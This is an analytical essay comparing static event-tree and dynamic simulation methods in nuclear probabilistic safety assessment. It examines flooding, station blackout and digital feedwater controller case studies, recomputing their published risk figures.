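The German safety organization GRS reported a much larger difference. Berchtold and Eraerds (2023), in *Dynamic and Classic PSA Plant Model Comparison*, studied a leak from a fire-fighting water pipe into the annulus, the ring-shaped space around a reactor's containment. Water enters at about 500 cubic meters per hour. The pumps that remove heat after shutdown are submerged at 1,274 cubic meters, so the staff have roughly two and a half hours to detect the leak, diagnose it and close a valve.

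Two static programs, RiskSpectrum and SAPHIRE, both gave a probability of 1.71 × 10⁻³ that the annulus floods, given the leak. Their agreement is little evidence that the figure is right, because GRS built the second model by converting the first. The dynamic model gave 4.80 × 10⁻⁶ for cases in which nobody manages to close the valves and 0.17 × 10⁻⁶ for cases in which they are closed too late. The total is about 340 times lower than the static result, but Berchtold and Eraerds call it preliminary.

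One sequence, in which the control room receives the alarm but fails to diagnose the leak, accounts for 99.6 percent of the static probability. The assumed probability of that failure is 1.7 × 10⁻³, and in the static model it leads straight to a flood. In the dynamic model, the control room responds to a failed diagnosis by sending two operators to the annulus, where they are certain to notice the water. Eventual detection is also certain in the dynamic model, because if every early signal fails, the rising water disables some venting equipment and sets off another alarm that always works.

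An analyst who accepted these assumptions could reproduce most of the result by hand. If the backstops always work in time, failed detection and failed diagnosis drop out of the calculation. That leaves the chance that the staff carry out the closure wrongly, which is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the chance that the first valve sticks and the backup valves then fail too, which is below 10⁻⁶. The sum is between 5 and 6 × 10⁻⁶, compared with 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ from the dynamic model.

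Berchtold and Eraerds argue that a static model cannot include the extra steps, because those steps always succeed and would make the existing branches pointless. That seems to be a reason to delete the branches rather than to simulate them. Timing matters because the operators have to reach the annulus before the pumps flood, but adding up the durations is enough to account for it. The first alarm comes within a minute, the failed diagnosis takes up to 70 minutes, the trip to the annulus takes a little over 30, and closing the valve takes up to 12. The total is just under two hours.

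The dynamic estimate is vulnerable because it assumes that operators sent to the annulus are certain to find the leak. If they missed it one time in a hundred, that alone would add 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and more than quadruple the estimate. The static model's uncertainty range would not have alerted analysts to its missing recovery step, because the range covered only uncertain failure data. Even its 5th percentile, 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, was above the dynamic result.

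GRS's final report, *Vergleichende Bewertung unterschiedlicher Methoden und Codes für eine PSA der Stufe 1* (Berchtold, Eraerds and colleagues, 2024), supports the static model's assumption that closing the valve too late is not a relevant cause of flooding. This was still the result when the analysis included wind, rain and black ice, which slow people working outdoors.

They also found a cliff edge, where a small change in conditions has a large effect. If a smaller volume of water is enough to do the damage, the probability of flooding through late closure rises sharply. For example, in the 2023 figures, the high-pressure injection pumps are submerged at 738 cubic meters, after about 89 minutes, while the venting equipment fails at 645 cubic meters, after about 77 minutes. A 70-minute diagnosis followed by a 12-minute closure is just in time to save the pumps but too late for the venting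 equipment. An analyst who settled the yes-or-no branches for one water level and reused them for another would miss this. The dynamic model did add information about timing here, although for a different flood from the one the static model covered. Berchtold and colleagues suggest transferring such findings into static models, which far more people use.

### Equivalent mission time

Engineers have been correcting static models to account for time since long before these studies, especially for station blackout, in which a plant loses all its alternating-current power. *Comparison of static model and dynamic model* (1992), from Korea Power Engineering, introduced an "equivalent mission time" for this purpose. Integrals that track failure and recovery through time give an accurate CDF, but evaluating them for every arrangement of backup power was slow. Analysts could use an equivalent mission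 time to get an accurate answer from the combined static and dynamic method.

The earlier diesel example shows how such a correction can work. Suppose the plant has only one diesel, which starts successfully and then fails at a rate λ per hour, and keep the two-hour limit and the two-hour average repair time. A static model multiplies the chance of failing at any time in 24 hours, about 24λ, by the chance that the grid is still down after two hours, e⁻¹. If the model also counts the hours the diesel ran before failing, the probability becomes

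∫₀²⁴ λ e^(−(t+2)/2) dt ≈ 2λ e⁻¹.

The static formula gives the same answer if the analyst enters a mission time of 2 hours instead of 24. The 24-hour estimate was twelve times too high.

With two diesels, both of which must fail while running, the equivalent time is about 2.8 hours, because only the later failure counts. The uncorrected estimate is 72 times too high. The equivalent time depends on the arrangement of the diesels, so an analyst who changes the arrangement has to recalculate it.

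*Comparison of event tree/fault tree and convolution approaches* (Kim, 2023) provides a modern version with realistic failure data. In its scenario, the emergency diesels have failed to start, leaving one alternative diesel and a steam-driven pump that can run for four hours on battery power. Kim compared an ordinary static calculation with a set of integrals and with 100 million random simulations of the failure and recovery times.

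| Method | CCDP |
|---|---|
| Static, steam-driven pump must run 24 hours | 1.63 × 10⁻² |
| Static, pump must run 4 hours | 1.42 × 10⁻² |
| Integrals over failure and recovery times | 9.54 × 10⁻³ |
| Random simulation | 9.55 × 10⁻³ |

The first correction requires changing only one input. The static model used the probability that the pump fails within 24 hours, although the pump's batteries last only four. Correcting this removes about a third of the overestimate. Most of the rest comes from sequences in which the alternative diesel runs for a while before failing. The static model assumes the grid has five hours to return, whether the diesel ran for ten minutes or ten hours. The integrals include the extra hours and match the simulation to within 1 percent in every sequence, without any reactor code.

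Analysts working with American regulatory models have had this kind of correction for years. Schroeder and Buell proposed it for the NRC's plant models in *Proposed SPAR Modeling Method for Quantifying Time Dependent Station Blackout Cut Sets* (2010). Knudsen, Wood and colleagues describe how SAPHIRE, the NRC's PRA program, applies it in *Convolution correction factor adjustments on static PRA models for event assessment* (2017). SAPHIRE calculates the exact probability of a combination of failures, divides it by the static probability, and multiplies the static result by that ratio. Knudsen and colleagues warn that the ratio must be recalculated when a component is degraded, because reusing the old one can make the risk look too high or too low.

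### Scenarios without an event tree

All of these corrections start from sequences that an analyst has already listed. DynaScen, a program from a group at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, instead generates the sequences itself. It assigns each pump, generator and operator action a random outcome and a random time, and its rules start further actions when their conditions are met. For example, if both emergency diesels have failed, the crew tries to start a backup generator. *Dynamic PSA-based Multi-unit Accident Scenario Modelling Approach* (Han, Kim and Kim, 2025) describes a test of the program on a loss of grid power.

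Han and colleagues' test separates the effect of timing from the effect of finer detail better than most. With the rules switched off, everything starts at once and DynaScen reproduces the static results almost exactly. Switching the rules on changes only the timing, because the researchers kept the static model's success criteria and had not yet connected a reactor code. With the rules on, the total risk from station blackout fell by 3 percent.

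The individual sequences changed much more, with dynamic values ranging from a tenth of the static ones to 9.3 times as large. The two extremes largely offset each other, as one sequence fell from 0.0261 to 0.0025 and another rose from 0.0033 to 0.0304. The first had been the second-largest contributor in the static model, and the other took its place. The static model was good enough for estimating the total, but anyone using its sequences to set priorities would have been misled.

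The order of events matters most directly when several reactors share a backup generator, because the generator goes to the reactor that requests it first. A static model needs assumptions about priority, while Han and colleagues only had to compare request times. Each reactor's CCDP was about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ when four reactors shared one generator, compared with 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ for a single reactor with its own.

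The next version also identifies which scenarios damage the core. In *DynaScen Framework for Dynamic PSA*, Park, Han and colleagues (2026) generated 100 million scenarios and did this both with engineering rules and with a neural network trained on runs of the reactor code MAAP5. The conditional core damage probability (CCDP) was 2.75 × 10⁻⁶ in the plant's static model, 2.63 × 10⁻⁶ with the rules and 7.22 × 10⁻⁶ with the neural network.

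Park and colleagues report that the rule-based result is 4 percent below the plant's own static figure, but it is slightly above the 2.59 × 10⁻⁶ that DynaScen gave when it reproduced the static model. Both differences are smaller than the sampling error, which is some 6 percent for about 263 damaging scenarios in 100 million, so the result shows no clear effect of timing on the total. The neural network's higher estimate comes from a net difference of fewer than five scenarios per million. Even a very accurate classifier can make that many mistakes, and Park and colleagues warn that such errors matter when the probability is this low.

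Individual sequences did show real timing effects. If the feedwater pumps run for 15 hours before failing, the core survives even when power returns after more than nine hours, a case the static tree counts as core damage. But most of the cases that turned out worse than in the static model did so because DynaScen used higher human error probabilities and a stricter assumption about how long the steam-driven pump can run. An analyst could add both to a static model in an afternoon.

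### Finding the boundary in the first place

Advocates of dynamic methods can accept most of this and still object that refining a static model works only if analysts already know what to refine. Choi and Kim could fit a curve because they knew which two times mattered and because acting later was always worse. With more actions, analysts may not know which times matter, and acting later may not always be worse.

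In *Dynamic Safety Assessment of Operator Action Timing in TLOFW Scenarios*, Choi, Jo and colleagues (2025) at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology studied a reactor whose steam generators have lost all their feedwater. The outcome depends on when the crew opens a relief valve, starts injection, switches the pumps to recirculation and restores the feedwater. Dividing the four times into steps gives 327,936 combinations. The team trained a neural network to predict the outcomes and ran the reactor code only for combinations near the predicted edge between success and core damage, which still took 19,670 runs.

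The crew may need to open the relief valve because injection cannot start until the pressure falls. But if they open it early and injection is late, water escapes with nothing to replace it. When feedwater returns after roughly 40 to 90 minutes, opening the valve promptly and injecting late therefore leaves fewer safe combinations than opening it later. A static analyst who took the latest permissible time for each action, on the usual assumption that earlier is safer, would get this wrong. The same simulations showed that the static criterion can also be stricter than necessary. It requires the crew to open the valve and start injection within 35 minutes, but Choi and colleagues found sequences in which up to three hours was soon enough.

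This is good evidence that a simulator can find interactions an analyst might not think of, but weaker evidence that those interactions change the risk. The team assigned no probabilities to the action times, so the dangerous combinations could be common or extremely rare.

The objection is stronger for new designs. Engineers have decades of calculations for large reactors, but *Development of DICE–Flownex for Dynamic Accident Sequence Analysis of SMRs* (Gwak, Lee and Heo, 2026) notes that the success criteria for small modular reactors are not yet well established, so there may be no reliable static tree to refine.

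Once the simulator has found the boundary, however, analysts can often go back to using the static model. In *Automatic Accident Sequences Generation for Dynamic PSA*, Jo, Bae and colleagues (2024) automated the conversion of simulation results into an event tree for pipe breaks in which the crew must start injection and recirculation by hand. They varied the break size and the two action times, located the boundary with 2,119 of 52,111 possible runs, and used an algorithm to choose the best few branching points for the tree. With two points, the tree allows 96 minutes to start injection for breaks of up to 2 inches and 15 minutes for larger breaks of up to 27 inches.

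| Branching points | Share of successful scenarios the tree recognizes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 35% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 79% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 18 | 99% |

A tree with ten points is still small enough for a person to read. The percentages count every combination equally, so they do not measure how much of the risk estimate is error. A few points might be enough if the missing combinations are unlikely, but even eighteen might be too few if a common combination lies near the boundary.

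Whether the boundary is worth finding also depends on the rest of the plant. If another safety system usually makes both late actions unnecessary, a complicated interaction between them may hardly affect the total risk. Choi and Kim returned to the small pipe break in 2026 in *Assessing the Risk Significance of Dynamic Interactions in a Conventional PSA Framework*. They say the apparent importance of dynamic sequences depends on how much of the plant the model covers and which safety functions it assumes are available, and they now describe the two approaches as complementary.

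## A station blackout at a boiling water reactor: 20,000 simulations against one event tree

In a station blackout, a nuclear plant loses both the grid and its emergency diesels. Until power returns, the crew has to cool the core with equipment that runs on steam or batteries. Almost every step has a deadline, so timing should matter more than in most accidents. In *Dynamic and Classical PRA*, Mandelli, Ma and Smith (2015) of Idaho National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research center, compared 20,000 simulated blackouts at a boiling water reactor with an event tree for the same accident. *Risk-Informed Safety Margin Characterization Methods Development Work* (Mandelli, Smith and colleagues, 2014) gives the full numerical results.

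### The accident and the sampled times

A boiling water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel. During a blackout, two pumps driven by that steam can still inject water at high pressure, though their controls need battery power. Relief valves send surplus steam into a large pool of water, which slowly heats up. When the pool reaches a temperature limit, the crew has to release the pressure in the vessel, which makes the steam-driven pumps unusable. The core then overheats unless power returns or the crew connects the plant's firewater system, which can inject water only at low pressure.

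The Idaho team simulated the plant with the reactor code RELAP5-3D. For each run, the program RAVEN drew values for 12 uncertain inputs. Most were times, such as when the diesels fail, how long they take to repair, when the grid returns, how long the batteries last (4 to 6 hours) and when each steam-driven pump breaks down. The others were whether either of two relief valves sticks open and how hot the metal cladding around the fuel can get before it fails. The team based the crew's action times on how complex and stressful each task is. Connecting the firewater takes 45 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30 minutes.

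### Matching each run to a branch

The static model had 54 sequences in three linked event trees. The team merged the trees into one with 18 sequences, which branches on how many relief valves are stuck open (none, one, or more), whether either steam-driven pump works, whether the crew gets firewater into the vessel, and whether power returns from the grid or a diesel generator in time. A script then assigned each simulation to a branch based on the state of the equipment.

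Every run fitted exactly one branch of the event tree, and its outcome always matched the one the tree gave for that branch. This agreement supports the tree less than it seems to, because a simulation stopped and counted as a success as soon as power returned, so no run could restore power in time and still damage the core. The comparison therefore tests the branch probabilities more than the tree's logic.

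Analysts normally calculate probabilities only for the sequences that end in core damage, but this comparison needed the static probability of every sequence. *Comparing Simulation Results with Traditional PRA Model on a Boiling Water Reactor*, a companion paper from 2015, describes three ways of solving the tree in the PRA program SAPHIRE. Two of them gave probabilities that added up to more than 1. The worse total was 1.68, because the calculation left out the chance that other safety functions succeed. The core damage sequences in the team's table add up to 0.037 before this is corrected and 0.030 after, a drop of 19 percent.

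### Where the 23 percent difference came from

Given a blackout, the probability of core damage was 0.0200 in the simplified static tree and 0.0154 in the simulations, which is 23 percent lower. The table shows the six branches in which no relief valve sticks open.

| Steam-driven injection | Firewater | Power back in time | Outcome | Static | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Yes | (not asked) | Safe | 0.21 | 0.10 |
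| Works | No | Yes | Safe | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Works | No | No | Core damage | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| Fails | Yes | (not asked) | Safe | No credit | 0.021 |
| Fails | No | Yes | Safe | 0.00086 | 0.0056 |
| Fails | No | No | Core damage | 0.0033 | 0.0050 |

The total changed little because larger changes in its parts partly offset each other. Core damage after both steam-driven pumps failed became 50 percent more likely, and its share of the total rose from about a sixth to a third, but it was still less likely than core damage with a pump working.

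Mandelli and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to the distributions for power recovery, firewater and the relief valves. These are inputs, and some of them differed between the two models. The static tree covered outages that start in the grid, while the simulations drew grid recovery times from a distribution for weather-related outages, which tend to last longer. Diesel repair times also differed. The static figures below come from the ratios between sequences in the team's table, and the simulated figures come from the distributions the team sampled.

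| Time elapsed | Grid still down, static | Grid still down, simulated | Diesels still down, static | Diesels still down, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% | 77% | 92% | 86% |
| 4 hours | 17% | 38% | 70% | 48% |
| 12 hours | 2% | 20% | 47% | 19% |

For the two sources combined, the chance of still having no power after four hours is 12 percent with the static inputs and 18 percent with the simulated ones. The simulations assumed a higher chance of long outages and still gave a lower risk. Entering the same recovery times in both models would require no new physics. Until that is done, the 23 percent figure does not measure the effect of modeling the dynamics.

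The relief valve results are harder to explain. The 12 branches with a stuck valve have a combined probability of 0.0011 in the static tree and 0.000016 in the simulations, about 70 times lower. Timing can't explain the difference, because whether a valve sticks was a yes-or-no draw, with a probability the team took from a standard PRA model. These branches account for only about 1 percent of the static core damage probability.

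Timing probably did matter for firewater. If both steam-driven pumps fail, the static model gives no credit for firewater, on the assumption that the crew would not have enough time to connect it. In the simulations, firewater arrived in time in about two thirds of those cases. One likely reason is that the simulated pumps start normally and break down later, when the reactor is producing less heat. The static tree allows only 30 minutes to restore power after the pumps fail, which is a reasonable limit for pumps that never started.

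The credit for firewater may have determined which method gave the higher risk. Of the simulated cases with neither pump nor firewater, 47 percent ended in core damage. If the runs in which firewater prevented core damage had ended in core damage at the same rate without it, the simulated total would have been about 0.025, a quarter higher than the static total.

That estimate is probably too high. Both pumps failed with a probability of about 3 percent in the simulations, eight times the static figure, but the sampled breakdown rates would produce only about 1 percent even over 24 hours. The script presumably also counted pumps that stopped for other reasons, such as flat batteries, and the static tree may cover some of those cases in other branches. Either way, an analyst could add a firewater branch to the static tree. Estimating its probability would require simulating how long the core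 lasts after the pumps fail at various times, but with far fewer than 20,000 runs.

The simulations showed how close some successful runs came to core damage, which the static tree could not. In these runs, the batteries failed and the fuel became very hot before power returned, just before the cladding would have failed. A tree that records only "safe" or "core damage" does not distinguish these near misses from other successes.

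### The seal leaks that both models left out

The pumps that circulate water through the reactor have seals that can leak during a blackout. The original static model included these leaks, but Mandelli and colleagues removed them from the comparison because they found their simulation of the leaks unstable.

This was a large omission. In the 54-sequence model, seal leaks occur in about 10 percent of blackouts but contribute 0.012 of the total core damage probability of 0.030, about two fifths. The static figure of 0.0200 appears to come from dropping those sequences and rescaling the probabilities of the others to add up to 1. If the simulations had left the seal-leak contribution unchanged, the reduction for all blackouts would have been about 13 percent instead of 23 percent.

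Seal leaks would also have been a good test of a dynamic model, because the leak rate determines how long the crew has to restore power. The static model handles this crudely by assigning every seal leak to the event tree for one stuck-open relief valve, which allows four hours to restore power. A simulation could have shown whether four hours is too long or too short.

Small changes in the total seem common in blackout studies. Han and colleagues found a reduction of only 3 percent in their test, and Park and colleagues found one of 11 percent when they deliberately raised the failure probabilities and judged core damage by engineering rules.

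### Raising the reactor's power

Given such similar totals, Mandelli and colleagues themselves ask whether the extra work is worthwhile. It requires building a validated simulator and running it thousands of times on powerful computers, but they give no figure for the cost of either. They answer that simulation is justified for studying the aging of plants that stay open longer and power uprates, in which an owner increases a reactor's output.

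They argue that an uprate changes timings throughout the accident. The pool heats up faster, so the crew has to release the pressure sooner, and the core then overheats more quickly, leaving less time to connect the firewater. A simulator carries these changes through to the result automatically, whereas a static analyst has to find and recalculate every probability that depends on them. The team concedes that this would take only a few simulator runs.

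*BWR Station Black Out* (Mandelli, Smith and colleagues, 2016) reports 10,000 simulations at normal power and 10,000 at 120 percent. The core damage probability doubled from 0.0098 at normal power to 0.0196 at 120 percent. In a much smaller, earlier set of runs, the diesels failed after one hour. The pool then reached its limit 4.5 hours after the blackout began at normal power, 3.9 hours at 110 percent and 3.5 hours at 120 percent.

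An analyst could have predicted at least part of the doubling from the smaller set. With the team's own recovery distributions, shortening the time available to restore power from 4.5 to 3.5 hours raises the chance of not restoring it in time from 16 to 21 percent, an increase of about 30 percent. Much of the rest of the doubling probably comes from firewater. If the crew had 80 minutes to connect it instead of 100 (illustrative figures), the chance of being too late would rise from about 5 to about 10 percent.

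An analyst who updated both time limits in the static model might therefore have come close to the simulated result. Updating only the more obvious limit would have missed most of the increase, and the best argument for the simulator is that it makes this oversight less likely. But the Idaho team did not calculate the uprate's effect with the static model, so how close a careful update would have come is unknown. The claim about aging has even less support, because the team left aging out of these accident simulations.

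Whether the oversight would affect a decision depends on how often blackouts happen. At the small fictitious plant described earlier, they happen about 10⁻⁴ times per year, so doubling the core damage probability would add roughly 10⁻⁶ per year to the CDF, about the lowest threshold in the NRC's guide. The incomplete update would put the increase at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per year. If blackouts were twice as common, the two estimates would fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

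The baseline is less certain than it appears from these figures. The core damage probability at normal power was 0.0098 in the uprate study, 36 percent below the 0.0154 in the comparison with the static tree. The team says the two analyses sampled slightly different variables. Choices within the dynamic method thus seem to have changed the result more than the switch from static to dynamic did, as also happened at Zion.

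### Finding the sequences that need simulation

*Mutual Integration of Classical and Dynamic PRA* (Mandelli, Alfonsi and colleagues, 2021) says that typically only a limited number of aspects of a static PRA need to be improved by simulation. They are hard to find at a reasonable cost.

One approach is to simulate many scenarios and look for disagreements. A project led by Ohio State University, with Idaho among its partners, did this for blackouts and pipe breaks at pressurized water reactors. According to its summary, *Integrating static PRA information with risk informed safety margin characterization*, the researchers varied up to 9 conditions for blackouts and 21 for pipe breaks, including when power returned and when the pump seals leaked. They ran 9,587 scenarios in RELAP5-3D and labeled each by whether the fuel cladding exceeded 2,100°F. They ran another 4,610 in MELCOR, which follows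 an accident beyond core damage, and sorted those by whether the radiation dose at the site boundary exceeded 10 rem, to help with decisions about evacuation.

The researchers grouped similar scenarios and compared them with the static results to identify the event tree sequences that needed dynamic treatment. They proposed, among other things, adding the missing branches to the static trees. The owner would then keep using an event tree, but would first need more than 14,000 simulations to find out where to change it.

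To reduce the number of simulations, Idaho researchers first used the static model in *Risk Informed External Hazards Analysis for Seismic and Flooding Phenomena* to find the branches where earthquakes and the resulting floods raised the CDF most. They then simulated only those branches, which left four sequences to run.

However, static screening can miss a sequence whose static probability is far too low. In Han and colleagues' test, the sequence that grew ninefold once timing was included had accounted for only about 1 percent of the static total. An analyst who simulated only the largest contributors would have missed it. A few exploratory runs on the smaller sequences, especially those that depend on how long equipment works before failing, would make such a miss less likely.

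### Blackout studies from 2026

*Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study*, which O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues presented at the PSAM18 conference in July 2026, proposes a common test problem for a pressurized water reactor. Researchers have published many dynamic blackout studies, but the cases differ so much that it is hard to tell which method is worth its cost.

The proposed problem includes events whose probabilities depend on the state of the reactor. The leak through the pump seals may grow once the coolant is hot enough to boil at the current pressure. Hot pipes weaken over time, and whether they rupture depends on their whole history of temperature and pressure. The crew is also more likely to forget to start a feedwater pump by hand when the water level nears the top of the fuel, because the model then raises its stress multiplier from 2 to 5. A static tree could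 approximate any one of these with extra branches, but representing them all together would be much harder.

O'Leary and colleagues do not yet report a risk estimate. They chose the events partly to demonstrate what dynamic methods can do, and they intend the problem mainly for comparing those methods with one another. The problem would be more informative about cost and benefit if a team also solved it with a well-refined static model.

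Another paper from the conference suggests how much such a comparison could depend on the reactor code. Kinoshita (2026), in *Contribution Analysis of Uncertainty Parameters in MAAP5 Dynamic Event Tree Simulation*, simulated a blackout at Zion 93 times, varying 31 uncertain physical parameters, such as how well heat passes from the fuel to the coolant. Without any return of power, core damage began between 2.3 and 3.9 hours into the accident. Kinoshita entered those times in a simple exponential formula for power recovery and obtained core damage figures from 6.23 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.12 × 10⁻⁵. (The inputs printed in the paper give values ten times lower, but the ratio between the two ends is the same.)

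Uncertainty about the physics produced a fivefold range, far wider than the 23 percent gap between the Idaho methods. But that range depends heavily on the assumption that power returns after one hour on average. With the slower recovery times from the Idaho simulations, the same spread in when core damage begins would change the probability by a factor of only about 1.6.

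## A digital feedwater controller: the US regulator funds both methods

A digital control system responds to a fault according to its program and stored data, unlike the pumps and batteries in the blackout studies. In the 2000s, owners of American plants were replacing analog controls with digital ones, and the NRC had no accepted way to include the new systems in a PRA. It paid two teams to work on the problem in parallel. A team led by Ohio State University used dynamic methods, while one at Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research center, used what the NRC called traditional methods.

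The Ohio State researchers made the case for dynamic methods in February 2006, in the NRC's *Current State of Reliability Modeling Methodologies for Digital Systems*. They worried that fault trees might miss interactions between the controller and the plant, or between parts of the controller, such as two computers that exchange data. But they found no published study comparing fault trees with dynamic methods on a digital system, and the few comparisons on other systems suggested that fault trees might be good enough for some of those systems. They picked two promising dynamic methods, using criteria they described as subjective, and called for a benchmark. The NRC then defined one, based on the feedwater control system of an operating reactor.

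### The controller and how it fails

In a pressurized water reactor, the feedwater system replaces the water that leaves the steam generators as steam. *A Benchmark Implementation of Two Dynamic Methodologies for the Reliability Modeling*, which the NRC published in February 2009, describes a benchmark plant with two steam generators, each with its own digital controller. Each controller is meant to keep the water level within 2 inches of a set point. It has failed if the level rises more than 30 inches above that point or falls more than 24 inches below it. Either failure normally shuts the reactor down.

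A main computer reads the sensors and calculates how far to open the valves and how fast to run the feedwater pump, and a backup computer can take over. Smaller controllers pass the commands to the pump, a main valve used above 15 percent power, and a bypass valve used below that.

The effect of some failures depends on what happened earlier. If both computers fail and the small controllers detect it, they hold the last valid command, so the main valve stays where it was. Whether this does harm depends on what the plant does next. If the reactor is raising power, the valve lets in too little water to replace the extra steam and the level falls, while if the reactor is reducing power, the valve lets in too much. A simple fault tree would include "valve sticks" but would not show which of these follows.

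The Ohio State team therefore tested the controller on a 24-hour maneuver. Power rises from 70 to 78 percent over eight hours, stays there for eight hours, and falls back to 70 percent over another eight.

### Working backward and working forward

The dynamic flowgraph methodology represents the system as a network of variables, such as the water level, the valve position and the condition of each computer. Each variable can take a few values, and tables specify how the values at one time step determine those at the next. The analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a low water level, and a program traces back through the tables to find every combination of earlier conditions that leads to it. The list is complete for the model as built, but the model has to be coarse because the number of combinations grows quickly with each step back. The team used eight-hour steps and judged three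 or four to be the practical limit for a system like this one.

The Markov cell-to-cell mapping technique works forward. It divides the range of the water level and other physical quantities into cells. For each equipment condition, a simulation of the steam generator shows which cell the plant moves to next. Combining these movements with the failure rates gives a very large Markov chain. Even after merging similar conditions, the team had 3,000 states for the equipment alone. This method tracks timing in much finer detail, but it shows only what happens from the starting conditions the analyst chose.

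Separate groups applied the two methods, partly so that neither would influence the other's modeling choices. The table gives their probabilities for the maneuver.

| Outcome | Flowgraph | Markov |
|---|---|---|
| Low level during the rise in power | 4.19 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.15 × 10⁻⁴ |
| High level, first flowgraph analysis | 3.34 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁴ |
| High level, extended flowgraph analysis | 6.68 × 10⁻⁴ | 7.40 × 10⁻⁴ |

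The first flowgraph result for high level was less than half the Markov result because it covered only failures that occur while power is falling. A valve that sticks earlier, while power is steady, does no harm at first but causes a high level once power starts to fall. Extending the analysis by one eight-hour step to include those failures doubled the probability.

The analysts had already worked out that this would happen and ran the extra step mainly to confirm it. The close agreement is good evidence that both groups did the calculations correctly, but little evidence that the probabilities are right, since both used the same system description and failure data.

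### How much of the result came from timing

The Markov model generated more than 7,000 distinct failure sequences for each outcome, many of them with two or three failures in a particular order. But sequences with a single failure made up more than 99 percent of the probability of both low and high level, so the order of failures had practically no effect on the totals.

The timing of a single failure did matter. Three failures account for nearly all of the risk, and the number of hours in which each leads to low or high level determines how that risk splits between the two. The rates below are the Markov results divided by those hours.

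| Failure | Rate per hour | Hours leading to low level | Hours leading to high level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main valve sticks | 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 | 16 |
| Computers fail and the last command freezes | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 16 |
| Small controllers lose power | 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 24 | 0 |

A stuck valve or a frozen command causes a low level if it happens while power is rising, and a high level if it happens during the other 16 hours. Loss of power to the small controllers sends the valve toward its closed position, which causes a low level whenever it happens. Multiplying the failure rates by the hours and adding the products gives 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ for low level and 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ for high level. The full Markov results for the 24 hours were 4.96 × 10⁻⁴ and 7.46 × 10⁻⁴.

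The rates come from the results they reproduce, so this is not an independent prediction, but it shows that the answer has a very simple structure. An analyst who knew the failure rates and which way each failure pushes the water level could have come within about 2 percent of the answer with a fault tree for each phase of the maneuver.

The NRC report nevertheless concludes that timing is significant, because the ranking of events changes when their order is considered. That ranking counts how many sequences an event appears in, regardless of how likely the sequences are. For example, loss of controller power as the third failure ranks first for low level because it appears in 937 sequences, although those sequences contribute almost nothing to the risk. When events are ranked by Fussell-Vesely importance instead, the main valve sticking as the first failure ranks highest, with 67 percent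 for low level and 89 percent for high level.

A better argument for the dynamic model comes from varying the starting conditions. The team normally assumed that water flowed into the steam generator at the same rate as steam flowed out. When they started with 1 percent too much feedwater, a valve that stuck while power was rising led to a high water level instead of a low one. An analyst using the simple table above would have got the direction wrong, and might not have thought to check. The exact starting condition is unclear, because elsewhere the team describes it as a water level 1 percent below normal.

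How much this affects the risk is unknown. The team points out that finding out would require checking plant records for how often the flows are out of balance and weighting the results accordingly. The imbalance also changes only the direction of the failure, so a stuck valve that leads to a high level instead of a low one still counts as one controller failure.

### What happened to the timing in the plant's PRA

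To estimate the effect on core damage, the Ohio State team attached the results to an existing static PRA in several ways, two of which gave risk figures.

In one calculation, the controller's failure starts the accident. The team created a short event tree for low water level and another for high. They passed only a frequency to each tree, so all the detail about sequences and timing was lost. Both trees then led to the same existing tree for loss of feedwater. The main result of the dynamic models, whether the level was too high or too low, therefore made no difference to the estimated risk.

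The core damage sequences in this calculation add up to about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. This total does not estimate the increase in CDF, so it should not be compared with the NRC's thresholds for an increase, although it is well above the highest of them. The team converted the probabilities for the maneuver into yearly frequencies as though the plant performed the maneuver every day, which implies a controller failure about every two years. They also did not subtract the contribution from failures of the analog controller that the digital one would replace. Without that figure, the calculation cannot show whether the upgrade raises or lowers the risk.

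In the other calculation, something else trips the turbine, and the controller then fails when the plant needs feedwater to remove heat. The new sequences add about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per year to the 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ from turbine trips followed by ordinary feedwater failures, an increase of about 16 percent. On its own, this increase would be below the NRC's lowest threshold. But the probabilities came from a reactor running at 70 to 78 percent power, whereas after a turbine trip the reactor is shut down and the feedwater system works in its low-power mode. The team acknowledges this and says the numbers only demonstrate the procedure.

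The NRC report describes the contribution to plant risk as modest, which fits the second calculation better than the first. The team warns against drawing conclusions from either, since they modeled only one control system and left out software design errors. They also mention a common complaint that dynamic methods have not produced a "smoking gun", a significant accident sequence that conventional models missed. They do not claim to have found one. They identified sequences that the existing PRA lacked but could not establish how much those sequences mattered.

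The team concedes that both methods are harder to use than fault trees. Tracing an outcome back with the flowgraph took a few hours of computing, and the software for the Markov method was still a research prototype. They defend the extra effort mainly by arguing that an analyst can reuse a model of a system for many different outcomes, whereas a fault tree covers only one. They did use one flowgraph model for both low and high level, but they give no labor figures for either method.

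### The traditional study also needed a simulator

Brookhaven's researchers set out to model the same kind of controller with fault trees and Markov chains, and they describe the result in *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009). They modeled it in more detail than the Ohio State team did, down to parts such as the converters that turn sensor readings into digital signals. At that level of detail, they found it impossible to work out by hand which combinations of failures would disable the system.

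They therefore built a simulation that ran the controller's actual software. They introduced component failures, alone and in combination, and recorded which caused the system to lose automatic control. They found that the order of failures could matter, since a failure that would disable the system on its own might not if another came first. A fault tree does not normally represent order, so they used a Markov chain to calculate the probabilities.

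Much of this is dynamic modeling by the definitions used for the earlier cases. The NRC called it traditional because it did not simulate the plant. The software received sensor readings for a reactor at full power, but no equations calculated how the water level would respond. At best, the two projects could therefore show whether it is worth adding the plant's physics to a model that already accounts for the order of failures, not whether dynamic modeling in general is worthwhile.

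Brookhaven's researchers give some reasons to expect the physics to add little. Their model assumes that the plant has settled after one failure before the next occurs. That is sometimes wrong, but the unsettled period is very short compared with a year, so an independent second failure is unlikely to fall within it. They say a plant model might help with sensor signals that drift slowly while still looking plausible. But they expect the effect of a drifting signal to be hard to model even with the physics included, because it depends on how the signal drifts and on what the plant is doing at the time.

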